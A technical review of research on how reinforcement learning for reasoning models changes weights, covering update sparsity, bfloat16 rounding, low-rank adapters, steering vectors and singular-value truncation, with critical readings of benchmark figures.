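# Low-rank weight updates and steering vectors that reproduce the gains of reasoning models

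## Weight updates, low-rank adapters and steering vectors

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out long working before they answer. The resulting *reasoning models* do much better on mathematics and other problems that take several steps. This training can normally adjust all of the model's billions of weights. Several research groups have found that it changes them in surprisingly limited ways, or that a model gets most of the benefit even when training can adjust very few numbers. Some argue that the original model could already reason and that training only brought out the ability.

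Researchers call the model before this training the *base model*. The term often means a model that has only been pre-trained on raw text, but several of the experiments start from an instruction-tuned model, which has already been trained to answer requests.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A weight is a number that training adjusts and then stays the same for every input. Most weights are in matrices. A matrix W with d rows and k columns turns an input vector x of k numbers into an output vector Wx of d numbers. The intermediate vectors that the model computes are its *activations*, which, unlike the weights, differ from token to token.

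Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of layers of the same design. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which processes each token separately. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, each layer has six large matrices, four in the attention part and two in the MLP (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*).

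The layers pass information to one another through the *residual stream*, a vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it, and the addition persists unless a later layer cancels it. A change to the stream at layer 10 therefore reaches every later layer.

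### What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning train on

The experiments use two kinds of training, which differ mainly in whose text the model trains on. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) the model gets a question x together with a finished solution y that a person or another model wrote. Training raises the probability of each token of y given the tokens before it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write the loss, averaged over the training examples, as

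L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where π is the probability that the model assigns. If the solutions are the written reasoning of a stronger model, the result is a *distilled model*.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) requires a way to check answers but no written solutions. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes the answer more likely if it passed. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under this name, replacing the learned reward model of earlier reinforcement learning on human preferences with a checking function. Each token contributes the same kind of gradient as in SFT, but the model generates y, and the reward R(y) multiplies the gradient.

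Most of the studies run RLVR with an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 in the original experiment, and the algorithm scores each answer against its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a learned model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones.

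If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the rewards provide no training signal. With GRPO, a model can therefore learn only from questions it sometimes answers correctly. This is one reason to suspect that GRPO strengthens abilities the model already has, although small gains over many rounds of training could enable it to answer harder questions.

The objective in *Tulu 3* also penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the starting one, which by itself would tend to keep the change small. Morris and colleagues leave out such a penalty in some of their runs.

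### Sparse updates and low-rank updates

*Full fine-tuning* can change every weight in a model. For each weight matrix, the *weight update*, ΔW, is the new matrix minus the old one.

A weight update can be small in more than one sense. *Update sparsity* is the share of weights that training left unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, define it as

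sparsity = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n

where θ⁰ and θ¹ are the model's n weights before and after training, and ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. In practice "unchanged" needs a tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, and all their models hold weights in bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit number format. A sparse update does not make a sparse model, since the weights that stayed put are mostly not zero and go on doing their work.

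The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can span. A rank-1 matrix maps every input onto the same line, so its outputs differ only in length and sign. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have any rank up to 4,096.

Sparsity and rank are different properties of a weight update and have to be measured separately. A 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix has only 4,096 non-zero entries out of 16.8 million, so as an update it would be 99.98% sparse. Yet it has full rank, because it carries every input direction through to the output. A matrix of ones has no zeros, but its rank is 1 because every output is a multiple of the same vector (1, 1, …, 1). The number of changed weights limits the rank of a matrix this size only when fewer than one weight in 4,096 changes.

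### Low-rank adaptation

Rank can also be a limit that researchers impose in advance. In *low-rank adaptation*, the method of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the original matrix W stays fixed and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added on top:

W' = W + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the rank of BA is at most r. For an input x, the layer outputs Wx + BAx. B starts as all zeros, so the model's outputs are unchanged when training begins. After training, one can add BA to W, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

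Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the resources that fine-tuning requires. For the largest GPT-3 model, they cut the file needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They also hypothesized that the weight change a task requires has a low "intrinsic rank", and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough in matrices whose full rank is 12,288. Their tasks included turning questions into database queries and summarizing conversations, which are very different from writing out long mathematical solutions.

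At r = 1 the two thin matrices shrink to two vectors, b and a, and the *rank-1 adapter* contributes

ΔWx = b(a · x)

The dot product a · x is a single number, so the adapter always adds a multiple of the same vector b, and the multiple depends on the input. If b is (2, −1), the adapter adds (6, −3) at a token where a · x is 3 and nothing at a token where a · x is 0.

### Steering vectors

A *steering vector* is simpler still. It leaves the weights alone and consists of a fixed vector s that one adds to the residual stream while the model runs:

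h' = h + s

where h is the stream's vector for a token at some layer. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, put one such vector at the end of every layer and trained the vectors by reinforcement learning. Other researchers compute a vector without any training, for instance from the difference between a model's activations on two sets of texts.

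A steering vector can be seen as a rank-1 adapter whose output doesn't depend on the input. The steering vector adds the same vector s at every token, whereas the rank-1 adapter adds b scaled by a · x, which varies with the input. If a · x equalled the same number c at every token, the adapter would always add cb and would therefore be a steering vector. An adapter can reproduce any steering vector exactly with a technique that Elhage and colleagues mention for constant terms in general. If every input has an extra entry that is always 1, a is 1 at that entry and zero elsewhere, and b equals s, then a · x is always 1 and the adapter adds s at every token.

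The comparison works for the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the MLP because they write directly into the residual stream. Adapters on other matrices, such as those that determine which earlier tokens attention draws on, have no such simple counterpart.

A low-rank adapter can end up behaving much like a steering vector even when it has room to do more. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined rank-64 adapters on single layers of Google's Gemma 3 12B after fine-tuning on tasks such as always choosing the risky option. They recorded the vector that the adapter added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Almost all of the vectors lay close to a single line, although the adapter could have used 64 directions. On a task of inferring a hidden arithmetic function,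 a fixed vector along that line matched the adapter in the early layers, though with more variance and worse generalization. None of these experiments involved training on long reasoning.

The same vector can also affect different prompts differently. Wang and colleagues always added their trained vector at the last token of the prompt, but the model made risky choices only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what later attention layers pick up from the trigger.

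For one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, and a residual stream of the same width, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it adds for an input x | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | ΔWx, with no limit on ΔW | 16,777,216 |
| LoRA of rank r | BAx | 8,192 × r |
| Rank-1 adapter | b(a · x) | 8,192 |
| Steering vector | s | 4,096 |

The gap between the last two rows widens over a whole model, because adapters usually go on every matrix, while steering vectors are added only once per layer. Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, has 32 layers with seven large matrices in each. Morris and colleagues put the minimum for rank-1 LoRA on this model at 3 million trainable numbers, compared with 131,072 for one steering vector per layer.

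### Benchmarks and the gap recovered

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics tests. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH500 contains 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection drawn from school competitions. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a much harder competition for strong high-school students, with 30 questions a year across two papers.

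To compare a small change with full training, researchers often give the share of the improvement that the small change achieves:

gap recovered = (score with the small change − base score) / (score after full training − base score)

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) report that a model scored 23.3% on the 2024 AIME before training, 50.0% with rank-1 adapters and 60.0% after full fine-tuning. The adapters therefore recovered 26.7 of the 36.7 points gained through full fine-tuning, or 73%.

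That figure is imprecise. The three scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 right answers out of 30, so the adapters recovered 8 of the 11 questions in the gap. One more right answer with the adapters and one fewer after full fine-tuning would have made it 90%, and the reverse would have made it 58%. Swings of this size are common. If a model has an even chance on each of 30 questions, its score has a standard deviation of nearly three questions from one run to the next. Averaging over repeated attempts helps, and Sinii and colleagues average over eight per question, but thirty questions are still a small sample of mathematics.

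An artificially low base score also inflates the share of the gap recovered, and this is harder to spot. Sinii and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, scores 0.63% on GSM8K before training, 73.84% with steering vectors and 78.91% after full reinforcement learning, so the steering vectors recover 94% of the gap. But their checker only accepts answers in a particular box notation, so a correct answer in any other format scores zero. If the untrained model could in fact solve 60% of the problems, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gap recovered would drop to 73%, and most of the 78-point improvement from full training would come from putting answers in the expected format.

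Baseline scores vary even for models that have learned to answer in the expected format. Morris and colleagues report a GSM8K baseline of 76% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one experiment and 88.2% in another, the latter taken from an earlier paper. The choice of baseline changes the apparent gain by about 12 points, so the ratio is best read alongside the raw scores.

### The three claims

Three separate claims support the case for small changes. The first is that few weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues report that reinforcement learning updates only 5% to 30% of a model's weights and leaves the rest effectively unchanged. The second is that a tiny adapter is enough. Morris and colleagues take this furthest, reaching 91% on GSM8K with 13 trainable parameters in a model of more than 7 billion. The third is that a few directions are enough, which Sinii and colleagues test with steering vectors.

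Any of these claims could be true without the others. The number of weights that change is a measurement of ordinary, unrestricted training. The experiments with adapters and steering vectors show what training can achieve under a restriction, and unrestricted training may well reach a similar score by changing the model in a different way. A sparse update can still have full rank, unlike a rank-1 adapter.

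None of these claims implies that the base model could already reason. To reach that conclusion, Sinii and colleagues assume that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains, not create new ones. They call this a working assumption, and their scores alone do not establish it.

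## How many weights reinforcement learning changes

The claim that few weights change rests mainly on a paper that Mukherjee and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. For most of their measurements, they compared pairs of published checkpoints from before and after a stage of training and counted the weights that differed by more than 0.00001.

### Counts from published models

Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged in the ten models in the main comparison. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the three models checked. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known model in the set, with GRPO directly from its DeepSeek-V3 base model. Training ran for more than 8,000 steps, yet 86.0% of the weights did not change.

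Mukherjee and colleagues use the term "reinforcement learning" broadly. Six of the ten models learned from fixed sets of answers through preference methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The other four generated their own answers during training, as models do in RLVR: R1-Zero, DeepSeekMath 7B and two 7-billion-parameter models trained with the algorithms PPO and PRIME. Among these four, the share of unchanged weights ranges from 68.5% to 86.0%.

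The changes are spread across the layers, and nearly every matrix changed to a similar degree, except that the layer-normalization weights, which rescale the activations, hardly changed. In the four models tested, the average rank of the updates was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. By this count, ordinary training changes a minority of the weights but, unlike LoRA, does not limit the changes to a few directions.

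### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the remaining weights matter for the result. The test has four steps:

1. Train a model in full from its starting weights θ_init, and call the result θ_full.
2. Mark every weight that changed with a 1 and every other weight with a 0. The marks form a mask, m.
3. Return to θ_init and train again on the same data, with the same settings and number of steps. Before each update, multiply the gradient by m, so that weights marked 0 cannot move.
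4. Compare the new model, θ_sub, with θ_full, both in test scores and weight by weight.

They ran the test once with DPO, on a model from the Tulu 3 family, and once with PRIME, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with questions from GSM8K and MATH. With PRIME, θ_sub scored 72.2% on MATH500 and θ_full scored 69.8%. The two models tied on the two easiest of the five difficulty levels, and θ_sub led by 5.2 points on the hardest. With DPO, θ_sub averaged 41.9% over five tests and θ_full averaged 40.3%.

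The difference on MATH500 is 12 problems out of 500. A score near 70% on that many problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so the result is good evidence that freezing the other weights did no harm but weak evidence that it helped.

The weights of the two models were also 90.5% equal with PRIME and 94.0% equal with DPO. Much of this agreement follows from the design, because weights outside the mask have their starting values in both models. Training could not change them in θ_sub, and the mask left them out because they had not changed in θ_full. Mukherjee and colleagues report that PRIME changes about 20% of a model's weights. If the mask was that size here, 80 of the 90.5 percentage points were certain in advance. The other 10.5 points would then mean that about half of the weights inside the mask also ended up equal.

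The mask also comes from the end of a full training run, so the experiment does not show how to pick the weights beforehand. It does not show that only these weights would work, either. The 13-parameter result of Morris and colleagues makes it likely that many other sets of a fifth of the weights could produce the gain. A random mask of the same size would have been a useful control.

### Overlap between runs

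If separate training runs kept changing the same weights, those weights might have a special role in the base model. Mukherjee and colleagues tested for this overlap by training an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model twice with DPO, varying only the random seed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights, more than in any model of the main comparison. Of the weights that one run changed, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance.

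The overlap also appeared between two runs with different seeds, training data and algorithms. Of the weights that changed under DPO, 59.1% also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

### Tests of the cause

Few weights change even without some of the common features of reinforcement learning that hold a model close to its starting point. One such feature is the KL penalty, which penalizes drift from a reference model. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8% of the weights stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, also made little difference. Earlier supervised training on similar data is not required either, since R1-Zero had none.

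In 21 checkpoints from a single PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell early in training and then levelled off at around 80%. About 72% of the weights never changed between checkpoints, 8% changed and later returned to their original values, and 20% ended up different.

The source of the training text mattered most. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct answers that the model itself had written, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same, even though this was supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The figure was 69.4% for a published model that had gone through repeated rounds of this procedure. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only 7.7% of the weights of Zephyr 7B Beta unchanged. They conclude that training on text close to the model's own output is a primary reason that reinforcement learning changes so few weights, since a model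 needs little adjustment to produce text to which it already assigns high probability. However, some of these comparisons involve published models trained with different settings, including the learning rate, which turns out to be very important.

### Rounding in bfloat16

All of these counts depend on how a computer stores the weights. A bfloat16 number has seven binary digits after the leading one, which gives 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give the distance between neighbouring values near a weight w as

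u = 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7)

which is always between |w|/256 and |w|/128. For a weight of 0.02 the distance is about 0.00012. The stored value changes only if training moves the weight past the midpoint between two neighbours, which is 0.000061 away.

Training steps are much smaller than that. Most of these studies use the optimizer Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's usual size. Each step is therefore roughly as large as the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a common choice for RLVR, a weight of 0.02 needs about 61 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. Gao and Gao estimate 50 to 200 steps for Qwen3-1.7B.

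Larger weights need more steps to change. Layer-normalization weights usually start pre-training at 1, where the midpoint to the next larger storable value is 0.0039 away and takes about 3,900 steps to reach. Rounding alone would therefore leave these weights almost unchanged, which matches the one exception Mukherjee and colleagues found among the layers.

Training software often preserves the small steps by keeping a second copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers, the *master copy*, and adding every step to it. It rounds the master copy to bfloat16 whenever it runs the model, and the rounded value changes once enough small steps have built up. Without a master copy, each small step is rounded away as soon as the software adds it to the weight, which can ruin training. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning*, a study of robot-control models, cites a case in which a model succeeded on 0% of a benchmark's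 tasks without 32-bit master weights and on 94% with them.

*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) also cites full fine-tuning of small language models in which 77% to 98% of the weights stored in bfloat16 never changed. Reinforcement learning is therefore not the only kind of training that can leave most weights unchanged.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO at a learning rate of 0.000003, and measured the gradients and the stored weights at every step. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but after rounding about 99% had the same value as before. Most weights therefore received a gradient but moved too little for the stored value to change, whereas Mukherjee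 and colleagues describe the weights that never changed in their PRIME run as untouched by training.

Rounding could also explain the overlap between runs more simply. Small weights change easily because the values they can be rounded to are close together, while large weights rarely change. Two runs from the same base model would therefore change many of the same weights even if their updates had nothing else in common. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that small weights change more often than chance predicts, but they argue that the geometry of the pre-trained model also affects which weights change.

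### What the tolerance hides

A fixed tolerance distorts the counts further. For weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues repeat the count in their appendix with tolerances down to 0.00000001, close to an exact comparison, and the result changes a great deal for some models.

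| Model | Training method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO (preferences) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO (preferences) | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Mistral 7B Base | SimPO (preferences) | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO (preferences) | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
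| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral ORPO Alpha | ORPO (preferences) | 53.2% | 50.4% |

In the appendix, the near-exact count shows that 50% to 88% of the stored weights were unchanged in each of the twelve models. Mistral ORPO Alpha is below the published range of 68.5% to 96.0% at either tolerance, and the main comparison omits it. The appendix also lists a SimPO model at 76.4%, but the main comparison lists the same model at 86.5%.

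The tolerance also matters for the retraining test. Mukherjee and colleagues report that θ_sub and θ_full are 100% identical at a tolerance of 0.0001, and take this as a sign that both runs converge to nearly the same weights. For weights above 0.0156 in magnitude, neighbouring bfloat16 values are more than 0.0001 apart, so two weights that agree within the tolerance must be equal. Smaller weights can differ by one or more bfloat16 steps and still pass.

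Perfect agreement at a tolerance of 0.0001 shows that the two trained models have similar weights, but it cannot show that the second run found the same solution as the first. If θ_full were also within 0.0001 of θ_init almost everywhere, the initial model would pass the same test almost as well. The appendix does not report how many weights moved further than that, because its largest tolerance is 0.00001. About six in seven of the changes it records for Eurus 7B are smaller than 0.00001, while over nine in ten of those for the PRIME model are larger.

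The figure for R1-Zero is harder to check because the appendix has no row for it. Mukherjee and colleagues do not specify the number format of the DeepSeek checkpoints. DeepSeek released the weights of both V3 and R1-Zero in an 8-bit format, so comparing them in bfloat16 would require converting them first. The 8-bit format has only three binary digits after the leading one, so its values are 16 times further apart than those of bfloat16, before allowing for scaling factors. If the comparison used converted weights, the 86.0% partly reflects this coarser rounding and is not directly comparable with the other figures.

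### Precision, learning rate and length of training

The most direct test of the rounding explanation is to train without bfloat16. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor*, a study of why reinforcement learning makes models forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. The same training with 32-bit numbers produced models that performed identically, but the weight updates were no longer sparse. They concluded that few weights had changed in their bfloat16 runs because the steps were too small to register in that format.

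Raising the learning rate has a similar effect. When Zhu and colleagues raised it enough for the steps to register in bfloat16, most of the sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky identify the learning rate as the main influence on how many weights change. They say reinforcement learning usually needs a lower rate than supervised fine-tuning because large updates make it unstable. In their experiments, rates above roughly 0.000005 destabilized training. Part of the difference in sparsity between the two kinds of training may therefore come from the learning rates people choose.

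The contrast holds under a stricter count. Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with one proportional to each weight, small enough to detect any change in the stored value. On this measure, 36% to 92% of the weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The two lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 38.4% and 36.3%, come from 1.5-billion-parameter models from the ProRL project, which continued training for more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code and other tasks. Most of the weights in these models changed, so the levelling off near 80% that Mukherjee and colleagues saw in their PRIME run is evidently not a general limit.

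Rounding cannot fully explain the unchanged weights, as Zhu and colleagues point out, because the training software they examined accumulates updates in 32-bit numbers. If a weight of 0.02 moved by 0.000001 in the same direction for 3,000 steps, it would pass about 25 neighbouring bfloat16 values. If a weight still has its original bfloat16 value after such a run, its steps must have largely cancelled out during training, leaving a net change small enough for rounding to hide.

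Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, report a measurement consistent with this explanation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on programming tasks by supervised fine-tuning and by GRPO, with the same learning rate, and at step 50 compared the current gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. A weight that would reach the midpoint after 61 steps in one direction would typically take 61², or about 3,700, if each step were equally likely to go up or down. The comparison covers a single step of each run, so it is only suggestive.

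### Other optimizers

The same 2026 paper shows that the number of weights changed depends strongly on the optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the weights, without Adam's rescaling. Researchers have generally found it a poor choice for training transformers, but in this paper it matched AdamW. On Qwen3-8B, the average over six tests was 55.8% with SGD and 55.6% with AdamW when answers were limited to about 3,000 tokens, and 70.0% and 69.5% when the limit was about 8,000. Results for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B were also close, with neither optimizer consistently ahead.

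AdamW changed far more weights than SGD. It left 91.3% of the weights of Qwen3-8B unchanged, while SGD left 99.99% unchanged. After a longer run of 500 steps on Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 86.7% and 99.8%. To find the reason, Mukherjee and colleagues tested Adam's two additions to SGD separately. Averaging gradients over time still left 99.99% of weights unchanged, but rescaling by the size of past gradients left only 86.5% unchanged. They suggest that the rescaling enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise remove.

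SGD needed a learning rate of 0.1 and AdamW used 0.000001, but these rates are not directly comparable. SGD takes large steps on weights with large gradients and barely changes the rest. Adam takes steps of similar size on nearly all weights, including many that seem to contribute little to the score. The number of weights Adam changes is therefore a poor estimate of how many the task requires.

These counts use the same tolerance and number format as the 2025 paper, so they also miss small weight changes. But in the 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues change their explanation. They now write that gradients would very probably not be sparse at unlimited precision, and attribute the low counts to many near-zero updates combined with rounding. This brings them much closer to their critics' view, although they still describe effective training as confined to a surprisingly low-dimensional part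 of the weights.

### Whether the hidden changes matter

A model that runs in bfloat16 cannot benefit from changes that rounding has removed, so its improvement comes from the minority of weights whose stored values differ. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found equal scores with 32-bit training, which suggests that the additional small changes contributed little in their tasks.

Gao and Gao found that a change far too small to show in most individual weights can alter a model's behaviour considerably when it affects nearly all of them at once. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. When the model ran in 32-bit numbers, one training step at a learning rate of 0.000001 raised its score on a set of 64 puzzles from 17% to 84%. The version rounded to bfloat16 still scored only 19% after three steps.

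They also tried rounding each weight up or down at random, with probabilities that keep its average value unchanged, so a weight a quarter of the way from one value to the next rounds up a quarter of the time. Random rounding alone made training collapse, so they computed the training loss on the same rounded copy that generated the answers. Across 25 matched pairs of runs on models of up to 4 billion parameters, the new method led by more than one point in 18, came within a point in 6 and fell behind in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 points. On the logic puzzles the main benefit was speed, since ordinary rounding needed about 40 more steps to reach the same level and finished 3.7 points lower.

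The weight changes that disappear in rounding do not always improve the model. With ordinary rounding, the 32-bit master copy sometimes scored 12 to 50 points below the bfloat16 model made from it. Training used only the rounded model to generate answers and compute rewards, so changes that existed only in the master copy were never tested.

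## The rank of the weight change and how much one direction carries

Mukherjee and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning produces updates of almost full rank. Rank counts directions regardless of their size, so a full-rank update can still have most of its size, or most of its effect, in a single direction.

### Singular values

The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) separates a matrix into its directions by writing it as a sum of rank-1 matrices:

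ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each v is an input direction of length 1. The matrix maps it to the matching output direction u and scales it by the singular value σ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The terms are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero.

The squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, so each one measures how much of the matrix's size lies along one direction. Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. Its rank is 100, but the top direction accounts for just over half of its size, since the squares add up to 199 and that direction contributes 100.

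Keeping only the k largest terms gives the closest possible matrix of rank k. This is the Eckart–Young theorem, which *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) describes as the basis of SVD compression. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, measures the concentration with a single number, the *effective rank*, 1 / Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is each direction's share of the squared size. The effective rank is 3.9 for the example above and would be 100 if all the singular values were equal.

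The size of a singular value is only a rough guide to its effect on the model's behaviour. A large singular value changes behaviour only if real inputs have a component along the input direction v and later layers respond to the output direction u. Researchers therefore have to remove directions and test the model without them.

### How rounding can raise the rank

Rounding may be one source of the high ranks. As an illustration, take the outer product of (3, 2, 1) with itself, on the left, and set every entry below 3 to zero:

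```
9  6  3          9  6  3
6  4  2    →     6  4  0
3  2  1          3  0  0
```

The left matrix has rank 1, since every row is a multiple of (3, 2, 1). A third of the right matrix's entries are zero, and its rank is 3. Its largest singular value, about 13.5, still accounts for 97% of the sum of its squared entries, so one direction dominates even though the matrix is sparse and has full rank.

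In real bfloat16 rounding, the cut-off varies with the size of the original weight. One could test whether rounding raises the rank in real models by taking a training run that keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and comparing the singular values of the update before and after rounding. If rounding is responsible, the update will have few sizeable singular values in the master copy and many after rounding. A simple control would be to add a rank-1 adapter to bfloat16 weights and measure the rank of the stored change.

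### Keeping only the top direction

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested how much of the improvement one direction per matrix can reproduce:

1. Compute ΔW for each weight matrix and decompose it.
2. Keep only the top term, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.
3. Multiply this term by α = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ‖, so that it is as large as the whole update was.
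4. Add the result to the base model and test it.

The reinforcement learning algorithms included PPO, GRPO and its variant DAPO, and the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The paper reports 8 models and 7 algorithms in its abstract, but 13 models and 10 algorithms in its introduction. On average, the truncated models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy.

That figure is a ratio of scores, although the abstract presents it as a share of the gain. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured 73.9% on MATH for Qwen3-8B-Base and 88.5% after reinforcement learning, so the base model already had 84% of the final score. A truncated model at 99.17% of the final score would still have recovered 95% of the gain.

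The rescaling in step 3 affects the interpretation more. In the DAPO model, the top direction has on average 19.3% of the update's norm, or less than 4% of its squared norm. This is well above the 3% of the norm expected in a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but far from a majority. Restoring the full norm requires an α of about 5, so the truncated model moves about five times as far along this direction as training moved it. When Cai and colleagues varied the multiplier, accuracy rose quickly, levelled off and peaked at about 0.7 of the full rescaling. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* that the top component has too little effect without rescaling.

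The experiment therefore shows that one direction per matrix is enough when amplified, but not that the original improvement came mainly through that direction. Cai and colleagues also tested other large directions one at a time. None did as well as the top one, but several contributed substantially. Many directions in the update may have similar effects, in which case amplifying one could replace the rest.

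Other kinds of training gave very different results on MATH500. In on-policy distillation, the model writes the text and a stronger model guides its predictions. The last three columns of the table show accuracy relative to the fully trained model.

| Training | Average norm of update | Top direction's share of norm | Top direction only | Top 50% of directions | Top 90% of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
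| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% | 80.3% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 23.3% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 12.3% | 46.8% |

The SFT model truncated to one direction did far worse than its starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, would have done. The truncated update must have damaged the model, perhaps partly because the rescaling multiplied an already large change by 13. But rescaling cannot fully explain the damage. With 90% of the directions kept, the update should need very little rescaling, yet the model still had less than half the accuracy of the full SFT model. SFT evidently depends on its smaller directions in a way that DAPO does not, although the two updates also differ in size by a factor of about a thousand.

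Truncation worked less well on checkpoints from early in training. It still worked outside mathematics, on a Qwen3-4B model that learned Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, by playing against itself. The full model won 65% of its games against a Google model, and the truncated model won 62%.

### What truncation loses

Later experiments show that truncation can lower scores outside mathematics. Ye and colleagues truncated five published models and tested them on instruction following, general knowledge and safety. In the four models trained only by RLVR, scores fell by about 3 to 7 points, except for one 3-point rise in instruction following. They conclude that the smaller directions preserve the model's other abilities.

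Amplifying the top direction could also explain the losses. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 74.6%, the reinforcement-learned Qwen2.5-7B-R1 scores 74.3%, and its truncated version scores 71.2%. If the instruction-tuned model is the starting point, as the layout of the results suggests, it also lacks the smaller directions, yet it scores higher than the truncated model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test that requires more reasoning, the three models score 45.0%, 52.9% and 49.6%, so the top direction recovered only 58% of the gap between the first two.

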